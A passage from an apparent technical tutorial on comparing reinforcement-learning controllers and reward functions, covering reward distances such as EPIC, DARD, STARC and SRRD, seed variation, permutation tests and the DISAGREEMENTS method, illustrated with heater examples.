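This comparison can also require many rollouts. If a controller enters a dangerous state in 1% of its rollouts, 100 rollouts have a 37% chance of missing that state, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 300. Small samples also exaggerate the distance, as they do for action probabilities. An engineer can estimate by how much by splitting one controller's rollouts in half and measuring the distance between the halves. A distance between two controllers means little unless it clearly exceeds this figure, measured with the same number of rollouts.

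The most serious objection is that the comparison holds only for the environment tested. The controllers that use the left and right heaters produce identical temperatures until the left heater breaks, and then one room goes cold. Yu's definition of equivalence addresses this by requiring two controllers to have the same trajectory distribution in every environment in a chosen family. That family includes a broken heater only if the engineer thinks to add one. Same-state comparison has an advantage here. On hard winter nights, the distance between the trajectories of heaters C and D is zero, however many nights the engineer records, but the engineer can present both with a mild afternoon without waiting for one to occur.

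## Comparing the reward functions directly

The reward functions of heaters C and D weight energy differently, at 0.1 and 0.5, even on the hard winter nights when the two heaters behave identically. A distance between reward functions measures that difference, and computing it doesn't require running either heater.

Comparing reward functions directly is most useful when nobody can read the formula. Engineers often train a neural network to produce the reward, using demonstrations of the task or people's choices between pairs of trajectories. They then need to know how close the learned reward is to the one they wanted.

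### Judging a reward by the controller it trains

The usual way to check a learned reward is to train a controller on it and watch what the controller does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* calls this the rollout method and describes two ways it can mislead. A controller may do badly because the reward is wrong or because training failed. It may also do well even though the reward is wrong. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The controller goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, the controller goes to C, the user's last choice.

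A maze experiment in the same paper shows that a controller can perform well even when the reward learned with it is poor. The experiment used AIRL, which learns a reward from demonstrations while training a controller. Two versions of AIRL produced controllers with true returns of −5.43 and −5.05, about as good as the −5.19 from training on the true reward. But new controllers trained from scratch on the two learned rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. The learned rewards were apparently reasonable only along the routes that the first controllers took.

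### Potential-based shaping

An obvious alternative is to evaluate both reward functions on the same transitions and subtract. (A transition is a single step, made up of a state, an action and the state that follows.) However, rewards can differ on every transition and still be equivalent. Doubling every reward doubles every return, which leaves the ranking of controllers unchanged. *Potential-based shaping*, which engineers use to speed up learning, is a less obvious example:

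R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state, and Φ, the potential, is any function that gives each state a number. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) after discounting, and so on, so over a long rollout everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). This remaining term depends on where the rollout starts, not on what the controller does. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are best, whereas any other kind of added term changes them for some reward and some environment.

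Suppose a room is either cold or warm, the heater earns 1 for every hour that ends warm, and γ = 0.5. Let the potential be 0 for a cold room and 2 for a warm one. The reward for warming the room then rises by 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 1, the reward for letting it go cold falls by 2, and the reward for keeping it warm falls by 1.

| Hour | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
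| Cold to cold | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Cold to warm | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Warm to cold | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Warm to warm | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The correlation between the two reward columns is only 0.71, although both rewards favour the same heaters. The last column comes from the method below.

### EPIC

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, which removes the shaping before comparing. The first step converts each reward function to a *canonical form*:

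C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × (mean reward from s′) − (mean reward from s) − γ × (overall mean reward)

The means are over independently drawn actions and next states. Raising the potential of s lowers both the reward for leaving s and the mean reward from s, so the effect cancels. The effect of the potential of s′ also cancels. In the example, the shaped reward averages 1 from a cold room, −1 from a warm room and 0 overall. Its canonical value for an hour that goes from cold to warm is 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 − 0 = 0.5. The original reward averages 0.5 from either room, so its canonical value for the same hour is also 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.5.

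The second step correlates the two canonical forms over a chosen set of transitions and converts the correlation r into the *Pearson distance*:

distance = √((1 − r) / 2)

The distance is 0 when r = 1, about 0.71 when the rewards are uncorrelated, and 1 when they are exact opposites. The two canonical forms in the table are identical, so r = 1 and the distance is 0. Doubling a reward doesn't change the distance, because correlation ignores scale.

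Suppose the transitions for heaters C and D cover every combination of a room at 15 or 20 °C and a heater off or at full power, equally often. The two heaters' rewards depend only on the power and the resulting temperature, so the canonical form shifts each reward by a constant. The correlation between them is (1 + 0.1 × 0.5) / √((1 + 0.1²)(1 + 0.5²)), or about 0.93, which gives a distance of 0.18. The two grid rewards described earlier, which favour different routes only on a slippery floor, are 0.27 apart.

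The set of transitions matters here as much as the state bank does in a same-state comparison. The paper demonstrates this with a reward called Mirage, which equals the true maze reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from random actions and almost zero on transitions from an expert, because both sets contained few transitions near that spot. On a mixture of the two, the distance was 0.397. The larger distance correctly indicated a problem, since controllers trained on Mirage had a true return of −30.4.

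EPIC distance predicted the outcome of training well for the learned rewards. Two rewards at distances of 0.1 or less from the true reward produced controllers almost as good as those trained on it, while the two AIRL rewards, at 0.4 or more, did not. The result was the same when the researchers moved the maze's wall and trained new controllers, although they had computed the distances in the original maze.

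### Two baselines and a guarantee

The paper tests two other distances. *Episode return correlation* (ERC) computes the return of each rollout under both rewards and takes the Pearson distance between the two sets of returns. If every rollout starts in the same state and either runs indefinitely or ends in the same state, shaping adds the same constant to every return, which doesn't change the distance. When the starting states vary, shaping can move the distance almost anywhere between 0 and 1. *Nearest point in equivalence class* (NPEC) searches the rescaled and shaped versions of one reward for the version closest to the other reward. In principle, shaping doesn't affect this distance, but in large problems the search is only approximate.

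In a task where a point moves along a line, two equivalent rewards had an EPIC distance below 0.001, an ERC distance of 0.56 and an NPEC distance of 0.58. The NPEC comparisons for this task took 31 hours, while the EPIC comparisons took less than two.

A small EPIC distance also limits *regret*, which here means the return lost under reward A by using the best policy for reward B:

regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖A‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

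‖A‖ is the root mean square of A's rewards. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and two policies that are exactly optimal. It also requires a finite number K such that, at every step, neither policy makes any transition more than K times as often as that transition appears in the comparison set. If the set omits a transition that either policy uses, no such K exists and the theorem does not apply. If K exists, the limit holds even in untested environments, a guarantee the rollout method lacks.

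The limit is very loose, however. For heaters C and D, there are eight combinations of starting temperature, power and final temperature, so K = 8 is always enough. With γ = 0.99, the formula limits the regret under C's reward to about 1,700, but the returns of any two controllers differ by at most 110. The limit would fall below 110 only if the distance were less than about 0.01.

### Steps that cannot happen

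EPIC's averages include transitions between every pair of states, even impossible ones, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward has no training data for such a step, so its value there is arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) therefore replaces the independently drawn next states with ones predicted by a model of the environment. The resulting Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) still cancels shaping but uses transitions that are possible or nearly so.

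In one task, an agent crosses an area full of bouncing balls. Controllers trained on one learned reward had a true return of 12.0, better than the 9.6 from training on the true reward. Yet the EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0.69, about the same as for an unrelated reward, while the DARD distance was 0.03. In a task with a simulated robot arm, one learned reward led to a return of 82.3 and another to 32.8. On transitions from random actions, EPIC placed the worse reward slightly closer to the true reward (0.165, against 0.182 for the better one). DARD ranked them correctly, but by a small margin (0.064 for the worse reward, 0.050 for the better one).

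Wulfe and colleagues warn that DARD becomes sensitive to noise when all the transitions available from a state have nearly the same reward, as happens with short time steps and a smooth reward. DARD also assumes the environment will stay much as it is. If the floor may become slippery, for example, EPIC's wider range of transitions is an advantage, provided the rewards are reliable on them.

### Bounds in both directions

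Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, criticise both distances and propose a family of replacements, whose name stands for Standardised Reward Comparison. A STARC distance removes shaping and also one further difference that has no effect on expected return. If an action leads to either of two states with equal chance, a reward of 1 in both cases is worth the same as 2 in one and 0 in the other. One way to remove both differences is to compute, for each state and action, the expected value of

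R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)

where V(s) is the expected return from state s under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. The method then divides each result by its overall size and measures how far apart the two are. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank every policy in the same order in that environment.

Skalse and colleagues prove two bounds. Suppose someone replaces one policy with another that reward B rates at least as highly. The loss under reward A is then at most

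U × (best return under A − worst return under A) × distance

where U is a constant. The second bound says that some such replacement loses at least L times the same product, where L is a smaller positive constant. Without a lower bound, two rewards could be far apart even though optimising one instead of the other would do almost no harm.

EPIC satisfies neither bound. Its guarantee measures regret relative to the size of the rewards, which may have little to do with how much reward a controller can gain or lose. If every controller earns between 1,000 and 1,001 points, losing 1 point is the worst possible result, but it is negligible relative to the rewards. EPIC can also give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* had already noted that no reward distance can have a lower bound that holds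 in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies do equally well and regret is always zero. STARC avoids this problem by fixing the environment, so the distance must be recomputed if the environment changes.

In an experiment with 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for a comparable version of STARC. Distances are harder to estimate in larger problems. With a robot arm that moves continuously, the estimated STARC distance between a reward and its own shaped version was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the true distance was 0. Skalse and colleagues attribute this to sampling noise, which always adds to the calculated distance. The estimates still put the four rewards they tested in the expected order, so in such tasks they are better for ranking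 rewards than for deciding whether two are equivalent.

### When most transitions are missing

Estimating V can take about as much computation as training a controller, and rewards were compared directly to avoid that training. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) makes this objection and returns to averages over sampled transitions. The paper addresses the problem of missing data. For example, a grid of 100 squares has 10,000 ordered pairs of squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time in four directions will produce fewer than 400 different transitions.

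Such gaps stop EPIC from cancelling the shaping. In an example with eight states, the researchers applied 1,000 random shapings to the same reward and computed the canonical value of one transition, which should be the same under every shaping. The standard deviation of this value was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing, and 7.36 with 77% missing.

Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) adds four more averages, chosen so that the leftover potentials cancel as far as the available data allow. They prove that the upper limit on its relative error from shaping is one third of EPIC's and half of DARD's, assuming the data contain nearly all the steps that follow naturally from the states involved. This overstates the improvement on DARD, because the relative error is the error divided by a ceiling that grows with the number of terms, and SRRD has eight terms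 while DARD has four. Before that division, SRRD and DARD have the same limit.

The experiments are better evidence for SRRD. Nyanhongo and colleagues created agents with different behaviour in seven settings, including StarCraft II and hospital records. They collected several sets of trajectories from each agent and obtained a reward function for each set, either written by hand or inferred from the behaviour. They then used a classifier to predict which agent a new reward function belonged to, based on the most similar known ones. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 combinations of setting and reward type, and more accurate than DARD in 24. The gains varied widely. For one type of inferred reward in a drone battle, accuracy rose from 63.7% with EPIC to 78.3% with SRRD, but for another in StarCraft II it rose only from 74.1% to 74.8%. The researchers did not classify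 the trajectories directly, so the study doesn't show whether going through reward functions helps to tell agents apart.

### Comparing rankings with a person's

The distances so far are hard to use for checking a new reward if nobody has written down the correct one. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compare the reward with a person's ranking of trajectories instead. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is a standard rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b:

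coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs whose order under the reward matches the person's ranking, and Q is the number whose order is reversed. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1 to 1.

Suppose a reward gives 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 4, so this driver ranks above a parked car under the reward. Most people would prefer the parked car. Adding certain success and a certain crash gives four options, which form six pairs. The human ranking and the reward ranking match on five of them, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

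Shaping cannot affect the coefficient if the items in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. The second ranking can also come from another reward function. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the coefficient this way to compare learned rewards with a known true reward, because training controllers for its long tasks would be impractical. According to the paper, the coefficient also reflects how a reward ranks all the trajectories, while a trained controller shows only those that the reward ranks highest.

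Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning. Participants repeatedly chose between two reward functions for a small game about finding food and water. When they saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. When they also saw the coefficient, they did so 93% of the time, and their average mental workload rating fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. But the ranking of 12 trajectories that stood in for an expert's came from the game's own performance measure, so it contained none of the mistakes a real expert might make. Muslimani and colleagues also did not count the time needed to produce a ranking.

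### Small changes in reward, large changes in behaviour

People who compare behaviour can reply that a reward function affects users only through what the controller does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that two different rewards can have the same optimal policy. If the heaters will only run on hard winter nights, the distance of 0.18 between the rewards of C and D makes no difference to anyone in the room. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) includes a distance that fits this view, because it is zero whenever two rewards have the same optimal policies in a given environment.

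Conversely, nearly identical rewards can produce different behaviour. An action's *value* is the return an agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Suppose one action has a value of 1.00 and another 0.99. An agent that always takes the higher-valued action will choose the first. If a change in the reward raises the second action's value by 0.02, to 1.01, the agent will switch to the second.

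*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses such jumps. The values are stable, because none can change by more than the largest change in reward divided by (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, changing the reward by 0.0002 at each step can still move a value by 0.02. The jump occurs because the agent picks the action with the largest value. Xu proves that when two actions tie exactly, an arbitrarily small change in reward can switch the choice. An agent that picks at random between the two tied actions also jumps, because breaking the tie changes its probabilities from 50% each to 100% and 0%.

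Xu also proves that *entropy regularisation*, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices random, makes behaviour change gradually. For example, if the agent chooses between two actions with probabilities proportional to exp(value / 0.1), and the first action's value is 1, raising the second's from 0.99 to 1.01 increases its probability only from 47.5% to 52.5%. However, the agent often takes the slightly worse action.

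These jumps do not contradict the limits on regret. In the example, the agent that switches loses only 0.01 under the old reward. A small reward distance can guarantee similar returns without guaranteeing similar actions. Whether a difference in actions matters depends on what the reward leaves out. If the tie is between identical heaters on opposite walls, it doesn't matter which one the controller uses. Xu is mainly concerned with language models, where a reward for correct final answers can give a sound argument and a fabricated one the same score. A small extra term, such as a penalty for length, may then determine which one the model writes.

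### Choosing a method

The methods answer different questions, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong.

| Method | Question it answers | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training a controller | What does this reward produce with this algorithm, in this environment? | Training runs and rollouts |
| EPIC | Are the rewards equivalent whatever the environment? | Reliable rewards for all transitions, even impossible ones |
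| DARD | Are they similar on steps that can happen here? | A model of the environment |
| STARC | How much could optimising the wrong reward cost here? | The returns of one fixed policy |
| SRRD | Are they similar, judging from incomplete data? | A sample of transitions |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | Does the reward rank outcomes as a person would? | A varied set of ranked trajectories |

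The last five save time for an engineer choosing a reward before training, and may reveal problems that would not show up in a test environment. Someone who buys a finished controller may not have its reward function. Trying to infer one from the controller's actions leads to the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate describe, because several rewards would explain the same actions. The buyer therefore has to compare behaviour.

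## Is the difference due to the reward or to training chance?

The distance between controllers trained on different rewards is hard to interpret without knowing the seed variation, which is the distance between controllers trained on the same reward with different random seeds. Suppose a buyer tests heaters C and D, whose rewards weight energy at 0.1 and 0.5, on a bank of winter and spring states and finds that their power settings differ by 0.15 on average. If retraining heater C with a new seed also changed its power settings by 0.15 on average, the difference between C and D would be no evidence that the weights matter.

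### Distances within and between rewards

To make that comparison, the engineer trains several heaters on each reward, using a new seed for every run and the same algorithm, settings and training time throughout. All the heaters then choose actions on one state bank, and the engineer measures the distance between every pair. Three runs per reward give 15 pairs, six that share a reward and nine that don't. The result is

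gap = average distance between rewards − average distance within rewards

If the averages are 0.15 and 0.08, the gap is 0.07, and retraining alone would account for about half of the difference the buyer saw.

An ordinary t-test on the 15 distances would be misleading because they are not independent. Each heater appears in five of them, so one odd training run raises five distances at once. A *permutation test* avoids this by shuffling the runs instead of the distances. If the reward made no difference, the labels C and D would be arbitrary, and any other division of the six heaters into two groups of three would be just as likely to produce a large gap. The engineer computes the gap for every division. The p-value is the share of divisions, including the real one, whose gap is at least as large as the real gap.

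There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six heaters to label C. Swapping the two labels leaves the gap unchanged, so only 10 of these divisions are distinct. Therefore p cannot fall below 1/10, even if the two rewards produce completely different heaters.

| Runs per reward | Pairs within rewards | Pairs between rewards | Distinct divisions | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.33 |
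| 3 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 12 | 16 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 20 | 25 | 126 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 90 | 100 | 92,378 | 0.00001 |

In the correlation matrix, heaters C1, C2, D1 and D2 grouped by reward, but four heaters can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so this grouping would occur by chance one time in three even if the reward had no effect. With four runs per reward, the probability of a chance match falls below the usual threshold of 0.05, though detecting a modest effect may take more runs.

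The engineer has to treat all the runs alike when building the state bank. If the states came only from C's rollouts, the D heaters would be acting in less familiar states, and the labels would no longer be interchangeable. The engineer can take the same number of states from every run, or use a log from some other controller.

A small p-value shows that the reward made some difference to the heaters, but it may only have changed how repeatable training is. Suppose every C heater uses half power, while each D heater uses either 0.3 or 0.7 with equal chance. The average power is the same under both rewards. With many runs, however, the average distance between rewards is 0.2, and the average within rewards is 0.1 (zero for C and 0.2 for D). Reporting the two within-reward averages separately shows that training is less repeatable under D.

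Changing the reward can also change what a controller learns without changing the goal. Potential-based shaping, for example, can speed up learning, so heaters trained for a limited time on shaped and unshaped rewards may differ. To test whether the energy weight matters, an engineer could train a third group on a shaped version of C's reward. If that group differs from C as much as D does, the difference between C and D may come from how training went.

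Distances based on rollouts also vary because the same controller can behave differently when tested twice. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) measured this with a low-cost robot arm that learned from demonstrations instead of rewards. One of its methods, Diffusion Policy, generates movements by gradually removing random noise. Results varied 3.0 times as much between different Diffusion Policy models as independent draws would have (p = 0.02), but repeat tests of the same model also varied 2.2 times as much (p = 0.07). Performance dipped when the models learned from 100 demonstrations, but two seeds for each amount of data were too few to separate the dip from chance.

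### Good controllers that behave differently

Hussing and colleagues measured seed variation on 18 simulated control tasks, with ten seeds for each task and method. They define the *behavioural consistency* of a training algorithm as

V = average over pairs of runs i and j of [average over states s of D(πᵢ(s), πⱼ(s))]

where πᵢ(s) is the distribution from which controller i draws its action in state s, and D is any divergence between two such distributions. The states come from rollouts of all ten controllers. V is therefore an average within-reward distance, and lower values mean more consistent training. For D, they took the KL divergence in both directions and averaged the two.

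The two standard algorithms tested earned high returns, but the divergences between their runs were very large. On a task where a cheetah-like robot has to run, three controllers trained with the same algorithm and the same reward started from the same position. One began with a small hop, another walked, and the third made a medium hop followed by a larger jump. If each had been trained with a different reward, an observer could easily have concluded that the rewards produced the three gaits.

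### How QED makes training runs more alike

The paper's method for reducing this variation is called Q-value Expectile Disagreement (QED). It builds on algorithms that learn to estimate the value of each action and choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(value / temperature). A higher temperature makes the choice more random.

Two training runs usually arrive at slightly different estimates. Suppose run 1 values full power at 1.00 and off at 0.90, and run 2 has these values the other way round. At a temperature of 0.01, run 1 almost always chooses full power and run 2 almost always chooses off, so the KL divergence between them is about 10. At a temperature of 0.1, they choose full power 73% and 27% of the time, and the divergence is 0.46. Hussing and colleagues prove that, with a finite set of actions,

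KL ≤ 2 × (largest difference between the two runs' values) / temperature

The temperature therefore needs to be high only where the runs' estimates differ, and it can fall as they converge. During training, however, a run has no access to another run's estimates. Many algorithms already have two neural networks, called *critics*, that estimate the same values. QED uses the difference between the two critics' estimates as a proxy for the difference between separate runs.

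In each state, QED samples eight actions from the current policy and finds how far apart the critics' estimates are for each one. It combines the eight differences into an expectile, a kind of average that gives extra weight to the larger ones. The temperature is then

temperature = critic disagreement / (k × number of action dimensions)

subject to a lower and an upper limit. The user chooses k, and smaller values make the runs more alike. QED does not search for the single action with the largest disagreement, because that would often be an action the critics have hardly any data on.

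The method depends on the two critics being a reasonable substitute for two runs. This is not obvious, because the critics, unlike separate runs, share the same training data. The paper's evidence is that, across the 18 tasks, early disagreement between the critics accounted for 77% of the variance in how much the value estimates differed between seeds.

QED reduced the divergence between runs about a hundredfold, and with a well-chosen k the returns hardly changed. At the strongest settings, an algorithm that supplements its experience with data from a learned model of the environment lost roughly 5% of its return, and a version of soft actor-critic lost more than 10%. Learning also took longer on some tasks, because the controllers keep exploring until the critics' estimates agree. QED adds little computation compared with the rest of training. Fixing the temperature at a high value also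 reduced the divergence, but at the lowest divergence it gave returns about 7% lower than QED's.

KL divergence also falls when policies become noisier, so added randomness could explain the whole reduction. To check this, the researchers ran the trained controllers for 100 steps at a time and added up the distances between their actions at each step. These totals also fell considerably, and fell further with smaller k.

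This check rules out the simplest objection, but controllers could also move closer together just by becoming less decisive. A high temperature pulls every controller towards choosing at random, and the average of a random choice is the middle of the range. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because indecisive controllers would probably not have kept their high returns, and the cheetah controllers trained with QED all started with the same wide jump.

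Hussing and colleagues suggest that more consistent training would help engineers who are adjusting a reward see the effect of each change more clearly. This is plausible but untested, since every task in the study had only one reward. QED pulls all controllers towards the same random behaviour, so it might also reduce the distance between controllers trained on different rewards. The effect of the reward would be easier to detect only if QED reduced the distance between controllers trained on the same reward by more than that.

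### Two controllers that balance a pole

Liu's study of pole balancing seems to show even greater variation between seeds. Agreement on fresh states was only at chance level (51.4%), despite a 56% overlap in if-then rules. However, the agreement figure comes from only one of the 28 possible pairs of controllers, and those two were not equally good. In held-out tests, one kept the pole up for the full 500 steps and the other for about 131.

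Chance-level agreement may not matter much in this task. The controller can only push the cart left or right with a fixed force, so it keeps the pole upright by switching rapidly between the two. When the pole is nearly vertical, a push in either direction does little harm because the next push can correct it. Two good controllers could disagree in half of these states and still balance the pole equally well.

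If this explained the result, the two controllers should agree once the pole leans noticeably and one push is clearly better. Agreement rose with the angle, but only from 50.2% near vertical to 55.8% at moderate angles.

The individual pushes also suggest a more serious difference. Of the 10,000 fresh states, half came from each controller's own rollouts. Each controller pushed left and right almost equally often in its own states, but nearly always pushed the same way in the other's. The stronger controller pushed left in 4,994 of the weaker one's 5,000 states, and the weaker controller pushed right in all 5,000 of the stronger one's. This pattern produces agreement about half the time, so the 51.4% does not come from two controllers switching out of step. Perhaps each one balances with the cart or the pole in a slightly different position, and pushes steadily back towards that position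 when it starts from the other's states.

Letting one controller take over from the other halfway through an episode would show whether the disagreement matters. If the pole stays up, the controllers differ mostly in style. It would also help to compare the four controllers that reached 500 steps in every test, because we would expect a good controller and a poor one to behave differently.

However, the same study also found that when two controllers both had a rule for the same situation, the rules specified the same push 99.9% of the time on average. Liu defined 256 situations by dividing each of the four state variables into four ranges. A controller received a rule for a situation if it had taken the same action there at least eight times and in at least 70% of its visits.

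Liu attributes this near-perfect agreement to the coarse ranges and warns against reading it as a shared policy. Such rules can match even when the controllers often act differently. Suppose two controllers each push left in 70% of the states within one combination, and their choices there are unrelated. Both receive the rule "push left", so their rules agree perfectly, but they choose the same push in only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the states. The rules also came from training records, when the controllers were still learning and choosing partly at random, while the test on fresh states used the finished controllers.

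The 99.9% figure measures agreement between coarse summaries, and the 51.4% figure comes from comparing one good controller with one poor one, so neither is a good estimate of seed variation in this task.

### Swimmers that mostly find one strategy

Separate training runs sometimes end in the same behaviour. In *Emergence of Chemotactic Strategies with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tovey, Lohrmann and Holm (2024) trained simulated microscopic swimmers to find the source of a chemical, as bacteria do. A swimmer can move forward, rotate clockwise, rotate anticlockwise or do nothing. It senses only how much the chemical concentration has changed since its last action, and its reward is positive when the concentration rises and zero otherwise. The researchers varied the swimmers' shape, size and speed, and ran the training 20 times for each combination of size and speed.

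The paths of successful swimmers looked almost identical, so the researchers compared the networks directly. They ran a same-state comparison with a very simple state bank, giving each network the same range of concentration changes, recording the probability of every action, and grouping the results.

About 83% of the successful swimmers learned to move forward when the concentration rose and rotate when it fell, much like the run-and-tumble motion of bacteria. Another 13% moved forward almost all the time and rotated only when the concentration was barely changing. The remaining 4% waited when the concentration fell and let the random motion of the fluid turn them. Only small swimmers used this strategy, because the fluid turned them faster than they could turn themselves.

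Some of the variation in strategy therefore came from differences in the swimmers' bodies, and consistency may have been higher than 83% if the bodies had been identical. But the task, with one number as input and four possible actions, also allows far fewer sensible strategies than controlling a running robot with many joints. The percentages also exclude the swimmers that failed to learn.

Even the controllers that learned the common strategy differed in which way they rotated. Each rotated in only one direction, and clockwise and anticlockwise were equally common. Suppose the concentration is rising in half the states of a bank and falling in the other half. Two of these controllers agree in every state if they rotate the same way, but in only half the states if they rotate in opposite directions. The average agreement between pairs would be 75%, even though all the controllers swim to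 the source in nearly the same way.

A researcher who trained one swimmer on each of two rewards would have a 50% chance of getting opposite rotations, and might wrongly conclude that the reward determines the direction. With three swimmers per reward, the chance that all three rotate one way under the first reward and all three the other way under the second is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. If the direction doesn't matter, the researcher can avoid the problem by counting both rotations as the same action. It is best to decide this before seeing the results, because merging actions afterwards could remove a real effect of the reward.

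### Studies that vary the reward

Wolf and colleagues trained climate-policy agents with three different rewards. All the agents began with the same mix of measures, but those penalised for intervening later did nothing as often as possible. The researchers concluded that the rewards had qualitatively changed the agents' policies.

The paper uses three training seeds per agent but does not report how much the mix of actions varied between seeds with the same reward. The later differences could therefore be partly due to seed variation. One of them is still fairly convincing because the reward should produce it. Under the penalised reward, taking one measure halves the reward for that step, taking both cuts it to a quarter, and doing nothing leaves it unchanged. An agent that has already steered the economy onto a safe path therefore has a clear reason to stop intervening. The other differences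 between the agents can't be predicted from the reward in this way, so they need to be compared with the variation between seeds.

Three seeds per reward could have been enough for such a comparison. A test of only two rewards could not have given a p-value below 0.1, but a single test of whether behaviour differed among all three rewards could have reached p = 0.004, because nine runs can be split into three groups of three in 280 ways. The paper also compares four learning algorithms and finds that behaviour depends strongly on the algorithm, so the test would have to use one algorithm at a time.

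Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, report the results of every training run, which makes the test possible. They trained a language model to follow a group conversation and decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. The model writes out its reasoning before it decides. One reward counted only correct decisions. The other added a bonus when a correct decision depended on the written reasoning, which they checked by cutting the reasoning short and seeing whether the decision changed.

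To measure the effect, they compared two ways of interfering with the reasoning: keeping only the first half of the text, and replacing the text with neutral filler of the same length. If the content of the reasoning matters, filler should change more decisions than cutting does. The *dependence gap* is the share of decisions that filler changed minus the share that cutting changed. It was 0.126 before reinforcement learning, and afterwards it was as follows:

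| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | 0.046 | −0.070 | 0.110 | 0.029 |
| With a bonus for using the reasoning | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.063 | 0.084 |

The mean is almost three times as high with the bonus, but the difference could be due to training chance. The two means are only 0.055 apart, while the three runs without the bonus range from −0.070 to 0.110, a spread of 0.18.

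The distance between two runs is the difference between their dependence gaps. It averages 0.073 for runs with different rewards and 0.076 for runs with the same reward, so runs with different rewards were no further apart on average. Six of the ten possible ways to divide the runs separate the groups at least as well as the real division, so p = 0.6. Testing the difference between the two means instead gives p = 0.5.

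A researcher with only one run per reward could have reached a confident but wrong conclusion. Mendi and Bent tested the dependence gap over many conversations within each run, and all six gaps were statistically significant. The three runs using the reward without the bonus had p-values of 0.02, 0.0015 and less than 0.000001, even though the second run's gap had the opposite sign. Testing more conversations would not have shown what another training run would produce, so Mendi and Bent argue that comparisons between rewards should count training runs, not test examples.

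The experiment does not rule out an effect of the bonus, because with three runs per reward, even a perfect separation would have given p = 0.1. The bonus may also have made training more repeatable, since the average distance between runs was 0.03 with it and 0.12 without it. Most of that difference comes from the single run at −0.070, so more training runs are needed to tell whether it is real.

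## Reading a controller's priorities from where it disagrees with another

A permutation test can show that the reward changed a controller's behaviour, but not how the change affects the people in the room. Suppose heaters C and D, with energy weights of 0.1 and 0.5, choose the same action in 94% of 1,000 winter hours. The agreement rate is the same whether the other 60 hours are scattered at random or nearly all fall on mild mornings. If nearly all fall on mild mornings, the disagreements show how each heater trades comfort against energy. A controller's *priorities* are the rates at which its choices trade one thing for another.

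### Trading warmth for power

For simplicity, suppose both heaters can only be off or at full power, and the warmth from one hour is gone by the next. On a mild morning the unheated room would be at 18 °C, which carries a discomfort penalty of 0.4 points an hour. Full power removes that penalty but adds one of 0.1 points under C's reward and 0.5 under D's, so C switches on and D stays off.

After three such hours, C has used three units of energy and kept its room warm throughout. D has used none, saving power by leaving its room 2 °C too cold, for a total of 1.2 points of discomfort.

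These choices also put limits on w. Staying off at 18 °C makes sense only if the penalty for an hour of energy is at least 0.4 points. If D switches on when the unheated room would be at 17 °C, where the discomfort is 0.6 points, then w is at most 0.6. An engineer who had never seen D's reward could therefore place w between 0.4 and 0.6, assuming the reward has this form and D learned it well.

### The DISAGREEMENTS method

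Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, automated the search for such moments. Their algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, produces short videos for people who have to choose between two agents. It works as follows:

1. Run controller A, and at every state ask controller B which action it would choose.
2. When the two actions differ, save the state and let each controller run from it for k steps.
3. Return to the saved state and continue with A until the next disagreement.
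4. Rank the disagreements by importance.
5. Show the top few, leaving out near-duplicates.

In the main experiments, each video showed five disagreements. All the saved states come from A's rollouts, so viewers also saw a second video in which B led and A was queried.

The ranking uses the controllers' own estimates of each state's value. These may be on different scales, so the algorithm divides each controller's values by the largest one in absolute size. It then adds the two controllers' values for each final state and takes the difference:

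importance = |V(A's final state) − V(B's final state)|, where V = V_A + V_B

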